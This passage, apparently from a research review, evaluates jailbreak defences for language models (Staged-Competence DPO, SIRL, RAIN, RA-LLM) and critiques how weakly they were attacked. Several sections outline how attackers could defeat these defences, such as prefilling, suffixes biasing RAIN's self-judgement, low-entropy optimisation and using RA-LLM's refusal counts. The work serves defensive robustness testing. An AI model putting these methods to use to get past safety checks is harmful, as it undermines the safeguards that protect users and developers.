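The Sequential row best isolates the effect of ordering, since that method differs from plain DPO only in the order of the pairs. Ordering helped on Llama and Yi but had no effect on Qwen. Both methods that update the reference helped on Qwen, so the updates may matter more than the order there. The comparison lacks a sixth method that updates the reference three times but keeps the pairs in random order, which could have settled this. The experiments therefore show that the full method beats plain DPO, but not how much of the gain comes from the curriculum.

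All five methods used the same learning rate and β, which rules out separate tuning for Staged-Competence. But nobody tuned them for plain DPO either, and a smaller β would also have let that model move further from its starting point.

The November 2026 revision of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* repeated the training with three random seeds and added three attacks. The gains shrank a little. The conference summary reported average reductions of 16% in harmful answers to plain requests and 20% in jailbreaks, and the revision reports 13.6 and 16.5 percentage points.

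### Results under five attacks

The revised averages for each model, in per cent, are:

| Model | All five attacks, plain DPO | All five attacks, Staged-Competence | Replayed GCG, plain DPO | Replayed GCG, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.6 | 22.7 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.0 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 13.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 30.8 | 8.8 | 16.4 | 2.7 |

The other three attacks are BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time; PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal; and an adaptive random search, which changes tokens in a suffix and keeps the changes that help the attack. Kumar and colleagues ran a new search for each attack against every trained model.

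Prefilling and replayed GCG succeeded on average about 35% of the time after plain DPO and 16% after Staged-Competence, a cut of more than half. The three attacks re-run on the trained model averaged about 39% and 24%, a cut of a little over a third. Staged-Competence therefore helps less when the attacker can search against the trained model, but it still helps. This is better evidence than exists for UDASA.

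The most striking result is for random search on Yi, where ASR was 38.3% after plain DPO and 5.8% after Staged-Competence. Each figure averages three separately trained copies of the model, attacked with the same 40 requests, so they correspond to 46 and 7 successes in 120 runs. Even if the three copies are counted as one sample of 40 requests, the 32.5-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 49 points. The weakest result is for PAIR on Llama, where the two training methods differed by less than one standard deviation.

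Better refusal of ordinary harmful requests could account for much of the fall in ASR, because a model that answers a request without an attack will often answer it with one. The models started with no refusals, and plain DPO only partly restored them. In the single-run results, Llama still gave harmful answers to an average of 24% of ordinary harmful requests across three benchmarks after plain DPO, and Qwen to 33%. Staged-Competence lowered such answers by 13.6 points in the revised averages, about as much as it lowered the ASR of the three re-run attacks. To check this explanation, a tester would need the rate of harmful answers to plain requests on the same 40 behaviours.

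This explanation fails for Yi. After plain DPO, Yi already refused about 91% of ordinary harmful requests, but random search still succeeded 38% of the time. The drop from 38% to 5.8% is too large to come only from requests that Yi would have answered without an attack.

It is unclear how much this training helps models that already refuse harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues also trained the original releases of all three models, with their refusals intact, but found almost nothing left to improve on plain requests. Plain DPO left harmful answers at 0.2% or less on AdvBench, and the largest change on any benchmark was from 6.7% to 3.8%. They report no attack results for these models. Such results would have allowed a closer comparison with UDASA and RAIN, which both start from models with some safety training.

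The effect also depends on the data. With a noisier dataset four times as large, Staged-Competence cut Qwen's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 58.5% to 23.2%, but Llama's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. Model size matters too, as it did for UDASA. On the two original attacks, its advantage over plain DPO was 5 points for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 26 to 27 points for the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion.

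Staged-Competence doesn't seem to work by refusing everything. On XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, the average refusal rate stayed below 2% on all three models. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

GPT-4o-mini judged every answer, and two of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts. Of the 100 answers it had called harmful, they found 1 harmless, and of the 100 it had called safe, they found 13 harmful. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the judge understates their improvement, since the plain DPO models give more harmful answers for it to miss. That follows if it misses the same share of harmful answers from every model. But if anything like 13% of the answers it calls safe are harmful, a measured rate of 5.8% could be far too low. The check also covered only plain requests, and judges tend to do worse on the odd answers that attacks produce.

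### How hard the attackers tried

The five attacks vary a lot in how hard they test the trained models. Kumar and colleagues ran GCG for its full 500 steps, but against the original chat models, and then replayed the suffixes on the retrained ones. The replayed suffixes seem to have added little. In the single-run results for plain DPO, they succeeded on 23.6% of requests on Llama, the same as the average rate of harmful answers to unmodified requests. On Qwen they succeeded on 26.9%, below the 32.9% rate for unmodified requests. The comparison is rough because the requests came from different benchmarks, but it suggests that this test mostly measured how often the models refuse harmful requests even without an attack.

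The re-run attacks had small budgets. BEAST ran for 30 steps, while the paper that introduced it, *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), uses 40 by default. PAIR had ten attempts per request, while Chao, Robey and colleagues, who designed it, report in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) that it finds jailbreaks in several dozen queries.

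The random search had 80 iterations with 16 candidate changes in each, or 1,280 candidates in all. A standard GCG run evaluates 200 times as many. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), which introduced the attack, allowed up to 10,000 iterations with one change in each, and restarts if the search failed. Even without a restart, that is about eight times the 1,280 candidates used here. It also combined the search with a prompt template adjusted to each model, whereas Kumar and colleagues describe only a suffix. They ran one search per request and call their figures a lower bound on what a larger search would achieve.

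A larger query budget can raise ASR substantially on some models and hardly at all on others. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares ASR after a single attempt with ASR after the maximum number of queries, for an attack it labels adaptive. ASR rose from 12% to 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, from 85% to 100% on Llama 3, and from 0.1% to only 2% on Llama 2. Extra search might therefore erase the difference between plain DPO and Staged-Competence, or it might raise ASR further for plain DPO while Staged-Competence stays low.

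Kumar and colleagues call the three re-run attacks "model-adaptive", which is accurate in that each search responds to the model it attacks. But they didn't redesign any of the attacks for Staged-Competence, so all three are generic optimised attacks. Since the defence consists only of new weights, these attacks do run against all of it. Their objective is a weaker point, because BEAST and the random search both try to make the model begin with words of compliance, and Staged-Competence may have made those opening words matter less.

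### Refusal beyond the first few tokens

In many models, safety training mainly changes the beginning of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. If training changes the probabilities of only the first few tokens, the model will nearly always open its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, and even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing once it has started. The model therefore looks safe in ordinary tests. But if something gets it to start answering without a refusal, it continues much as it would have before safety training, because the probabilities of the later tokens, given the tokens before them, have barely changed.

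Qi and colleagues found that making an unaligned model more likely to begin with a simple refusal phrase improved its safety to about the level of a properly aligned model. Training can therefore reach a low loss through this shortcut, which leaves little pressure for further change. The shortcut explains why prefilling works and why GCG can get a whole harmful answer by optimising for a few words.

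Later work describes the same pattern. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that safety training changes the early tokens of an answer and leaves later ones close to the base model's. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats this pattern as a known property of current models and tries to use it by having the model assess the request and reach an explicit decision before it answers.

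A model's internal state can indicate that it is writing something harmful even when its output gives no sign that it will stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the further the answer had gone.

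Kumar and colleagues measured how deep their own training reached. For each token yₜ of an unsafe answer, they computed the suppression

δ(t) = log π_unaligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is positive if training made that token less likely. They averaged it over 200 rejected answers that had played no part in training, up to the 128th token. Staged-Competence suppressed the unsafe text more than plain DPO at virtually every position, and its total suppression was about three times as large on all three models.

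The prefilling results are consistent with this. In single runs, the ASR of prefilling fell from 46.5% after plain DPO to 24.2% after Staged-Competence on Llama, from 51.7% to 16.2% on Qwen and from 26.5% to 9.2% on Yi. A stronger refusal phrase at the start of the response could not have caused these drops, because the tester had already filled in the first 20 tokens with a harmful answer.

Together, the two measurements make a real gain more plausible than it is for UDASA, where a change in opening style could explain much of the result. The suppression figure alone is weaker evidence. DPO directly lowers the probability of answers like those in the test, and updating the reference lets the model lower it further, so strong suppression is close to what the training optimises. The figure also covers only particular texts, and an attacker could succeed with any of thousands of other harmful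 answers.

Deeper suppression also makes the re-run attacks harder to interpret. If a model can begin with "Sure, here is how to" and then refuse, an attack that optimises for those words may reach its objective and still fail. Kumar and colleagues found the largest gains under GCG and random search, which both optimise for an opening. The smallest gain was on Llama under PAIR, which scores the complete answer and revises its prompt accordingly. We would expect this pattern if part of the gain comes from a mismatch between the attack's objective and the trained model. An attacker who knew about the training would optimise for more of the harmful answer or score the whole answer.

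### Rewarding the model for confidence

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards pure self-alignment. Its method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), rewards a model for answers it is confident about and needs no preferred answers, outside scorers or labels.

They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many. At position t, with a vocabulary of tokens v, the entropy is

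H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

and the reward for an answer of T tokens is minus the average:

r = −(1/T) Σₜ H(t)

Low entropy can serve as a safety signal because chat models are trained extensively to refuse and do so in a few stock phrases. On 1,000 jailbreak attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of 0.48 for safe answers and 1.16 for harmful ones. The three other models that Shen and colleagues tested showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

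Harmful and safe answers still overlap in entropy. Shen and colleagues report Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics from 0.30 to 0.57 across models. The statistic is the largest gap, at any entropy threshold, between the shares of harmful and safe answers above that threshold. On Llama 3.2 3B, where it was 0.30, a threshold that caught 70% of harmful answers would also catch about 40% of safe ones, so entropy would make a poor filter there. A reward can tolerate more noise because training averages over thousands of answers.

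For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and training compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Training makes answers with positive A more likely and those with negative A less likely. Suppose three of the answers are refusals with entropies of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the fourth is harmful with an entropy of 1.2. The refusals get A values of about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the harmful answer gets −1.7. Training therefore pushes the model away from the harmful answer even though nobody has identified it as harmful.

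But A is relative, so unless all four answers score the same, at least one is rewarded. If all four are harmful, the most confident harmful answer becomes more likely. The method reinforces whichever answer the model is most confident in, so it depends on the model already refusing at least some of the time.

Shen and colleagues trained for 30 steps on about 15,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, without the answers. Control experiments support their explanation of why the training worked. When they reversed the reward, so that uncertain answers scored highest, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 72.1% of attacks, down from 84.3% before training. With random rewards, it resisted 85.2%, almost the same as before training.

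### Which of the attacks adapted to SIRL

The main results cover 20 jailbreak methods applied to 100 harmful requests. Converted from defence rates to average attack success rates, in per cent, they are:

| Model | Before training | DPO on labelled pairs | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

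In this fixed-prompt test, Shen and colleagues generated the attacks with the original Llama 3.1 8B and replayed them on every model. Many of these prompts were weak to begin with, as the low attack success rates before training show. SIRL beat plain DPO by only one to four points, although it used no labelled pairs and did less damage to ordinary conversation.

A second experiment used GCG, PAIR and random search, all of which Shen and colleagues describe as adaptive. On the two Llama models, GCG and random search never succeeded. On the Qwen models, GCG succeeded 3% to 6% of the time and random search 11% to 29%. PAIR ranged from 0% to 11% across the four models. Random search therefore brought the defence rate on Qwen as low as 71%, below the minimum of 89% that the abstract claims against everything "from static prompts to adaptive attacks".

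The paper's appendix lists only GCG and PAIR as attacks optimised directly on each target. If the random-search suffixes came from Llama 3.1 8B like the other replayed prompts, an attack made for a different model succeeded up to 29% of the time, and a fresh search on the Qwen models would probably do better. The zeros on the Llama models would also be weak evidence about how a search against the trained weights would perform. The paper doesn't report the number of steps or queries for any of the three attacks, so it is hard to compare their strength with that of the attacks budgeted for Staged-Competence.

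None of the 20 methods was a prefilling attack, which is a serious gap for SIRL. When Shen and colleagues sorted tokens by function, phrases such as "I cannot" had the lowest entropy and phrases that signal compliance had the highest. Their examples of SIRL's answers are one-line refusals followed by an offer of other help. Rewarding such answers could mainly strengthen the opening, which is the shortcut that Qi and colleagues describe. DPO trains on complete harmful answers and lowers their probability at every position. SIRL trains on a harmful answer only when the model happens to write one, so the model is never trained to recover from a harmful opening that someone else supplied. Testing SIRL with prefilling, or measuring how much it lowers the probability of harmful answers at each position, would show how far into an answer the training has an effect.

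Refusals are also the easiest confident answers to learn, so the model can learn to refuse too often. Shen and colleagues found that mathematical performance rose early in training, then declined as the models began to refuse harmless questions, which is partly why they stopped at step 30. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, the defence rate rose to 99.7%, but scores on a set of reasoning tasks fell by 5.6 points. They report no results on XSTest or a similar test.

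### Confidence that an attacker can influence

SIRL uses confidence only as a reward during training. After training, the model answers as usual and nothing checks its entropy, so an attacker doesn't have to make a harmful answer look confident, only find inputs on which the safety training fails.

There is some reason to expect the lesson to carry over, because Shen and colleagues measured the entropy gap on jailbreak attempts and not just on plain requests. But those attacks didn't try to change the gap, and optimised attacks can change it as a side effect. GCG raises the probability of each token in its target string, and a nearly certain token has low entropy. If one token has probability 1 − ε and the vocabulary has V tokens, the entropy at that position is at most

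−(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ε log ε + ε log(V − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that comes to 0.17. The average for the same model's safe answers was 0.48. An attack that makes each token of its target opening 99% certain therefore makes the start of a harmful answer more confident than a typical refusal. The rest of a long answer may still be uncertain, which would keep the average entropy of the whole answer high. The signal can therefore remain informative over the whole answer but be misleading at the opening, where a shallowly aligned model either refuses or complies.

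An attacker could have more influence if the developer kept training on user prompts. Because SIRL needs no labels, such prompts are convenient to use, but no step in the procedure would detect a successful jailbreak among them. If all four sampled answers to a prompt were harmful, the reward would make the most confident one more likely. Shen and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed public dataset and a model that already refused most harmful requests.

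If a system checked entropy while answering, an attacker could optimize against that check directly. The attack on HiddenDetect worked by adding the detector's signal to the GCG objective, and average entropy is just as easy to compute from a model's token probabilities. Nobody appears to have tried this against a safety signal based on entropy. A simple experiment would search for inputs that produce harmful answers with entropy as low as that of refusals, and count how often the search succeeds before and after training.

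## Self-evaluation while generating: the RAIN method

RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive INference) uses a signal from the model every time it answers, whereas SIRL uses one only in training. The model writes a few tokens, judges whether the text so far is harmful, and can go back and try other words before the user sees anything. On Vicuna 33B under GCG, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 94% without RAIN and 19% with it, using the same weights.

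Li and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that alignment only teaches it which kinds of answer to give. If so, a search at the time of answering could find those kinds of answer without further training. They use the model itself to evaluate candidate answers during the search, because models can often identify a text as inappropriate even when they would have written it.

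### How the search works

In ordinary generation, a token is final as soon as the model has chosen it. RAIN delays the decision. It treats the request and the answer so far as the root of a tree, where each branch is a possible next "token set", a short run of tokens. To choose one, it repeats four steps:

1. Start at the root and follow the branch with the highest selection score at each fork, until the tree ends.
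2. Ask the model whether the text up to that point is harmful, and turn the verdict into a score.
3. Sample several continuations from the model and attach them as new branches.
4. Go back to the root and update the value of each branch on the path.

To get a verdict, RAIN uses a fixed prompt to ask the model whether the assistant's response is harmful, with two options, A for harmless and B for harmful. A second version of the prompt swaps the labels. Li and colleagues don't explain the swap, but language models often favour one letter whatever it stands for, and asking both ways should cancel that bias.

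A branch's value is the average score of all the judged texts that pass through it. RAIN also applies part of each verdict to similar branches at the same fork, which it finds with Sentence-BERT, the encoder UDASA uses to compare answers. For a branch with a similarity of 0.9, the verdict counts as 0.18 of a visit. A bad verdict on one wording therefore slightly lowers the value of close paraphrases. If all the candidates are nearly alike and score badly, RAIN samples another candidate.

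The search runs for a minimum number of rounds, then stops when the most-visited branch at the root has a high enough value or when it reaches a fixed maximum number of rounds. RAIN then commits to the most-visited branch and starts a new search for the next token set. Later searches can't undo that choice. The algorithm has no step that refuses outright, so if the rounds run out and every branch looks harmful, RAIN still commits to the one it visited most.

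### The selection score

The score that decides which branch to follow is

v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

where v is the branch's average value, p is the probability the model gave it, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all the branches at that fork. The constant c, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls how much the search explores. The first term favours branches that the model has judged harmless. The second favours probable branches that the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

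In an example with invented numbers, the search reaches a fork with two branches. Branch A begins to comply with a harmful request and has a probability of 0.8, while branch B begins a refusal and has a probability of 0.2. The model scores every text under A at 0.1 and every text under B at 0.9, and a branch has a value of 0 before its first visit. If we leave out the updates to similar branches, the search goes as follows.

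| Round | Earlier visits to A and B | Selection score of A | Selection score of B | Branch followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | A, the more probable |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |
| 3 | 2 and 0 | 0.85 | 0.57 | A |
| 4 | 3 and 0 | 0.79 | 0.69 | A |
| 5 | 4 and 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 | B |
| 6 | 4 and 1 | 0.82 | 1.35 | B |

The search keeps following B in rounds 7 to 9. B then has five visits and A has four, so RAIN can commit to the refusal even though the model alone would have complied four times out of five.

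The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If a suffix had raised A's probability to 0.99, the search would first try B in round 164. The search might not even have B as an option, since ten samples from the model would contain no refusal about 90% of the time. A suffix that makes compliance more probable also weakens the search, even if nobody designed it to.

### Results under GCG

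Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Vicuna on AdvBench. For the white-box attack, they optimised a separate suffix for each model and request. For the transfer attack, they optimised one universal suffix on the 7B and 13B models together, so the 33B model was the only one not used to optimise it.

| Attack and method | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, without RAIN | 86% | 83% | 94% |
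| White-box, with RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
| Transfer, without RAIN | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Transfer, with RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

In the white-box test, RAIN prevented 16% of the successful attacks on the smallest model (7B), 54% on the middle one and 80% on the largest (33B). Chance can't explain the result for the 33B model. The paper doesn't give the number of requests, but if there were 100, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in attack success rate would be roughly 66 to 84 percentage points for the 33B model and about 3 to 25 for the 7B model.

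Li and colleagues found that removing parts of the search raised the white-box ASR on the 13B chat version of Llama 2 from 19% to as much as 27%. The 19% matches the figure for Vicuna 33B only by coincidence. They give no ASR for the same Llama model without RAIN, so the share of the total gain that comes from those parts can't be determined.

RAIN took about four times as long as normal generation on LLaMA 30B, averaged over ordinary dialogues. The slowdown is smaller for larger and safer models, according to the notes Li and colleagues published with their code. It is probably greater under attack, because the search stops early only when it finds text that scores well.

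### Why larger models gain more

Li and colleagues also measured how often a model's judgement of harmfulness agreed with GPT-4's. They used dialogues from the HH dataset, which contains sensitive questions but no optimised attacks.

| Model family | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B or 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 52% | 60% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 2 | 52% | 61% | not tested | 98% |

A search guided by verdicts can't improve the output much if the verdicts carry little information. Suppose a model judges correctly with probability a, on both harmful and harmless text, and each verdict scores 1 for harmless and 0 for harmful. Harmless branches then have an average value of a and harmful ones 1 − a, a gap of 2a − 1. The gap is 0.96 at 98% accuracy and 0.04 at 52%. In the two-branch example, if every score equalled its average, the refusal would overtake the compliant branch after 9 rounds at 98%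 accuracy, 13 at 81%, about 115 at 61%, and about 3,600 at 52%.

The results on ordinary dialogues fit this account. RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from 82% to 97% on LLaMA 30B and from 64% to 69% on LLaMA 7B. It made little difference on two smaller models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters.

Accuracy is an incomplete measure of the judge, though. LLaMA 30B gave harmless answers to 82% of the HH questions without RAIN. If the accuracy test used answers like those, a judge that called everything harmless would have scored 82%, slightly better than the model's 81%. Li and colleagues don't report what share of the texts was harmful, or how many of the errors were harmful texts judged safe and how many were safe texts judged harmful. Avoiding the first kind of error matters most in a defence against jailbreaks.

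The accuracy figures also come from LLaMA and Llama 2, while the attack results come from Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. Fine-tuning may have made Vicuna a better judge, but some evidence suggests it judges poorly. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) omitted a response-checking defence from one comparison because it did not work reasonably well on Vicuna 13B. However, RAIN more than halved the white-box ASR on a model of the same name and size.

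If Vicuna 7B judges about as well as LLaMA 7B, its verdicts are close to chance. Yet RAIN lowered its ASR by 14 points in the white-box test and 25 in the transfer test, so something other than good judgement may have contributed. GCG suffixes may be so brittle that any change to the way the model answers can disrupt them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes the prompt and doesn't ask the model to judge itself, cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 4%. It cut the success rate of PAIR, whose prompts read like normal language, only from 69% to 55%. If RAIN's gains came from the same brittleness, they would also shrink against an attack such as PAIR.

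### Verdicts on text an attacker has shaped

Even 98% accuracy on ordinary dialogues would not tell us how accurate the verdicts are under attack, because it is an average over texts that nobody chose to fool the judge. An attacker looks for the 2% that the judge gets wrong, or for kinds of text that hardly occur in the dialogues. We need to know the accuracy on the worst inputs an attacker can find within a budget, and nobody has measured that for RAIN.

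Li and colleagues point out that attackers can't change the prompt that asks for the verdict, because it belongs to the defender. But the conversation is inserted into that prompt, and in the paper's illustration of the search, the inserted text includes the user's request. The model therefore reads the attacker's words, including any adversarial suffix, when it judges its answer. An attacker can also influence the verdict indirectly, by getting the model to write a harmful answer in a form that looks innocent.

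RAIN can also detect harm too late. It evaluates an answer a few tokens at a time, and the first sentence of a dangerous answer can be harmless on its own. By the time the harmful part appears, RAIN has already fixed the opening. It can still steer the rest of the answer towards something safe, but by then the model is likely to continue complying.

Averaging over many verdicts reduces the effect of random mistakes. If a judge is right 61% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine verdicts is right about 75% of the time. This may be why RAIN worked fairly well on Llama 2 13B, where human raters found 96.6% of its answers to HH questions harmless, compared with 89.5% without RAIN. But errors caused by an attack are unlikely to be independent, because the same suffix precedes every branch of the tree. If the suffix biases the verdicts, it tends to bias them all in the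 same direction, and averaging does not remove that bias.

The GCG results are indirect evidence that Vicuna 33B still judges some attacked text correctly, since RAIN stopped most attacks that worked on the plain model. But GCG was not optimized to mislead the judge.

### What the attack left out

GCG computed its gradients on the plain model, and its objective included neither RAIN's search nor its verdicts. In Li and colleagues' published code, the user first generates the suffixes and saves them to a file, then runs RAIN on that file. So although the suffixes were white-box attacks on the model, they were fixed before RAIN ran.

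They also shortened the attack to 100 steps to save time and kept GCG's other settings at their defaults. This was enough to break the plain Vicuna models on most requests, so the shorter attack doesn't make the baseline look unduly safe, but it could still overstate RAIN's robustness. More steps would usually make compliance more likely, and the two-branch example shows how much longer the search then needs to reach a refusal. A 500-step run would test this without any redesign.

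A test can miss most of a system's weakness if the attack is optimised against a different setup from the one being tested. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found such a mismatch in the original code for testing StruQ, which computed GCG's loss with one prompt template and measured success with another. The original test gave an ASR of 15% on Mistral 7B, while a replication with the same number of steps gave 88%. The mismatch in the StruQ test affected only formatting, whereas the one in the RAIN test covered the whole search procedure.

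Li and colleagues acknowledge the gap in only part of the paper. When discussing the attack results, they write that RAIN has potential to improve robustness "under the fixed settings" of the attack by Zou and colleagues, and they add in a footnote, "We do not claim robustness against adaptive attacks." They write that testing this would require newly designed attacks, which they considered outside the paper's scope. But they end the same discussion by crediting RAIN with "significant adversarial robustness". In the abstract, they write that RAIN "establishes a new defense baseline" and report the fall from 94% to 19% without the qualification. A link post on the AI Alignment Forum also reports the fall in its title without the qualification.

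### No later test of RAIN

No one appears to have published an adaptive test of RAIN since. Sun and colleagues' comparison with UDASA also used only GCG and may have reused the original figures.

One reason is that RAIN is slow. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, considered RAIN for their comparison but left it out because it took too long to run. RAIN is also missing from the six existing defences that *SafeDecoding* (2024) used for comparison, which it describes as efficient, and from the five baseline defences in *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences. Including RAIN in JailbreakBench would not have shown whether it withstands adaptive attacks, because the benchmark's figures for defended models come from attacks optimised on the undefended model and then replayed, as in the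 original RAIN test.

### What a fair adaptive test would include

The attack has to run against the full search loop. The tester would send each candidate input through RAIN and score RAIN's final answer, rather than the plain model's probability of starting with "Sure". Attacks that learn from outputs, without gradients, can be strong. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), fixed templates jailbroke the undefended open model GPT-OSS-20B 12% of the time, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the same model succeeded 94% of the time.

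If an answer from RAIN takes four times as much computation as an ordinary one, the 800 queries per case that Nasr and colleagues allowed their search would take the same computation as 3,200 ordinary answers. Even if RAIN ran several times slower than that under attack, a laboratory would have enough computation to run the test on a hundred requests.

The attacker's objective should also account for the model's verdict on its own text. An attack can get past RAIN either because the judge scores a harmful answer as harmless or because the search runs out of rounds before finding a harmless alternative. The final answers alone don't distinguish these failures, so the tester should also record the verdicts and compare them with human labels for the same texts. This would provide the missing figure for the judge's accuracy under attack and help developers decide what to fix, since a better judge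 would not help if the search had run out of rounds.

Some of the testing needs a person rather than an optimiser. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) studied a layered defence for systems that feed retrieved documents to a model, and bypassed the first layer without any optimisation. That layer's effectiveness depended entirely on one indicator, which dropped to zero when a single formatting choice was left out. A tester who had read how RAIN's self-evaluation works might find a similar shortcut that an automated search would miss.

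Because RAIN samples its candidates at random, the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. A single run is therefore an unreliable way to choose between two attack candidates. Even with 20 runs, the standard error is 11 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%. Repeating runs takes a lot of computation, but testers have considered it before. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023) estimated that a gradient attack would need about 20 times as much computation per step to account for the randomness of its own defence.

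Repeated runs also matter for the final measurement. If the same 19% of requests succeeded every time on Vicuna 33B, retrying would not help the attacker. But if every request had a 19% chance on each run, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 88% of the time.

Finally, RAIN needs to be compared with a control that uses the same amount of computation, because almost any defence can look good against a model that generates only one answer. The simplest control samples several complete answers and keeps the one the model itself judges least harmful. Li and colleagues tested this on ordinary dialogues with 500 answers per question, a much larger budget than RAIN's. The control raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers from 82.2% to 88.1%, while RAIN reached 97.0%. The control had no effect on LLaMA 7B. They conclude that there are too many possible answers for random sampling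 to find good ones, and that RAIN's search is more efficient because each evaluation guides what it tries next.

That advantage may not hold under attack. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Llama 3 8B under a prefilling attack that supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. At roughly equal computation, keeping the best of several complete answers reduced the ASR to about 50%, while two kinds of tree search left it at about 70% and 80%. The searches used much of their computation to judge fragments, whereas the simpler method judged each answer once. The experiment used a separate safety classifier as the judge, only about 30 requests, and answers of at most 32 tokens, so it doesn't establish how RAIN would compare. But the ranking is the opposite of the one Li and colleagues found on ordinary dialogues, which is enough reason to run the control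 under attack.

A second control would keep RAIN's search but replace the verdicts with random scores. If the ASR fell nearly as much as it does with real verdicts, the gain would come from disturbing brittle suffixes, not from self-evaluation. Vicuna 7B is the natural model to test first, since its judgement may already be little better than random.

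## Self-checks and longer reasoning under adaptive attack

Researchers have tried adaptive attacks on several defences that resemble RAIN, all of which have a model re-examine a request or its own answer. Some repeat the model's refusal check or ask it for a verdict, one trains it to retract unsafe text, and reasoning models can think for longer. In most cases the developers attacked their own defence, so how informative the reported attack success rates are depends on how hard they tried to break it.

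### Repeating the refusal check on thinned requests

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* introduced RA-LLM, a defence that uses the model's own refusals to detect attacks. The model first answers the request as usual. If it doesn't refuse, RA-LLM makes 20 copies of the request, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and has the model begin an answer to every copy. It rejects the request if more than 20% of these answers (at least five) open with a standard refusal phrase. Deleting tokens tends to break an adversarial suffix, while the harmful request often stays clear enough for the model to refuse it.

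RA-LLM cut the ASR on Vicuna 7B from 98.7% to 10.7% against suffixes that GCG had optimised on the undefended model. The defended model still answered nearly all harmless requests. The check added less than 20% to the answering time, partly because ten tokens per copy are enough to spot a refusal. However, this overhead was measured on attack prompts, where RA-LLM can stop after counting five refusals. Harmless requests need all 20 copies and probably take longer to check.

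To get through, an attacker needs only a prompt that usually still works after losing 30% of its tokens. Let q be the share of all possible thinned copies that the model would refuse. The chance of at most four refusals among 20 copies is 96% if q is 10%, 63% if q is 20%, 24% if q is 30%, and 0.6% if q is 50%.

RA-LLM's developers also prove that it will reject an attack under certain conditions, but with the default settings the proof can cover only attacks that add a single token. The proof requires that the chance of a thinned copy losing every token the attacker added exceed the 20% threshold. That chance is 30% for one added token and less than 9% for two, and a standard GCG suffix has 20 tokens.

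The developers then tried three adaptive attacks. The simplest repeated the finished suffix several times, so that random deletion would be less likely to destroy it.

| Copies of the suffix | ASR on the plain model | ASR with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 2 | 46% | 5% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% |
| 5 | 31% | 3% |

Repeating the suffix lowered the ASR with RA-LLM, but mainly because it made the attack much less effective on the plain model. Of the requests that still worked on the plain model, RA-LLM let through 10% to 18%, about the same share as without repetition. The developers had optimised the suffix to work as a single copy, not repeated. A fairer test would use a longer suffix optimised from the start.

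For the second test, they ran two black-box-style searches, TAP and AutoDAN, directly against RA-LLM. TAP has another language model refine candidate prompts, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks to make a chosen opening to the response more likely. Neither search succeeded. But RA-LLM returned the same refusal, with the same probabilities, whenever it rejected a prompt, so its responses gave no indication of which rejected prompts had come closer to succeeding. RA-LLM's developers suspect this is why both searches failed. Nasr and colleagues avoided the same problem by rating failed attempts on a scale. Against RA-LLM, an attacker with the model's weights could count how many of a prompt's 20 copies the model refused and favour prompts with fewer refusals.

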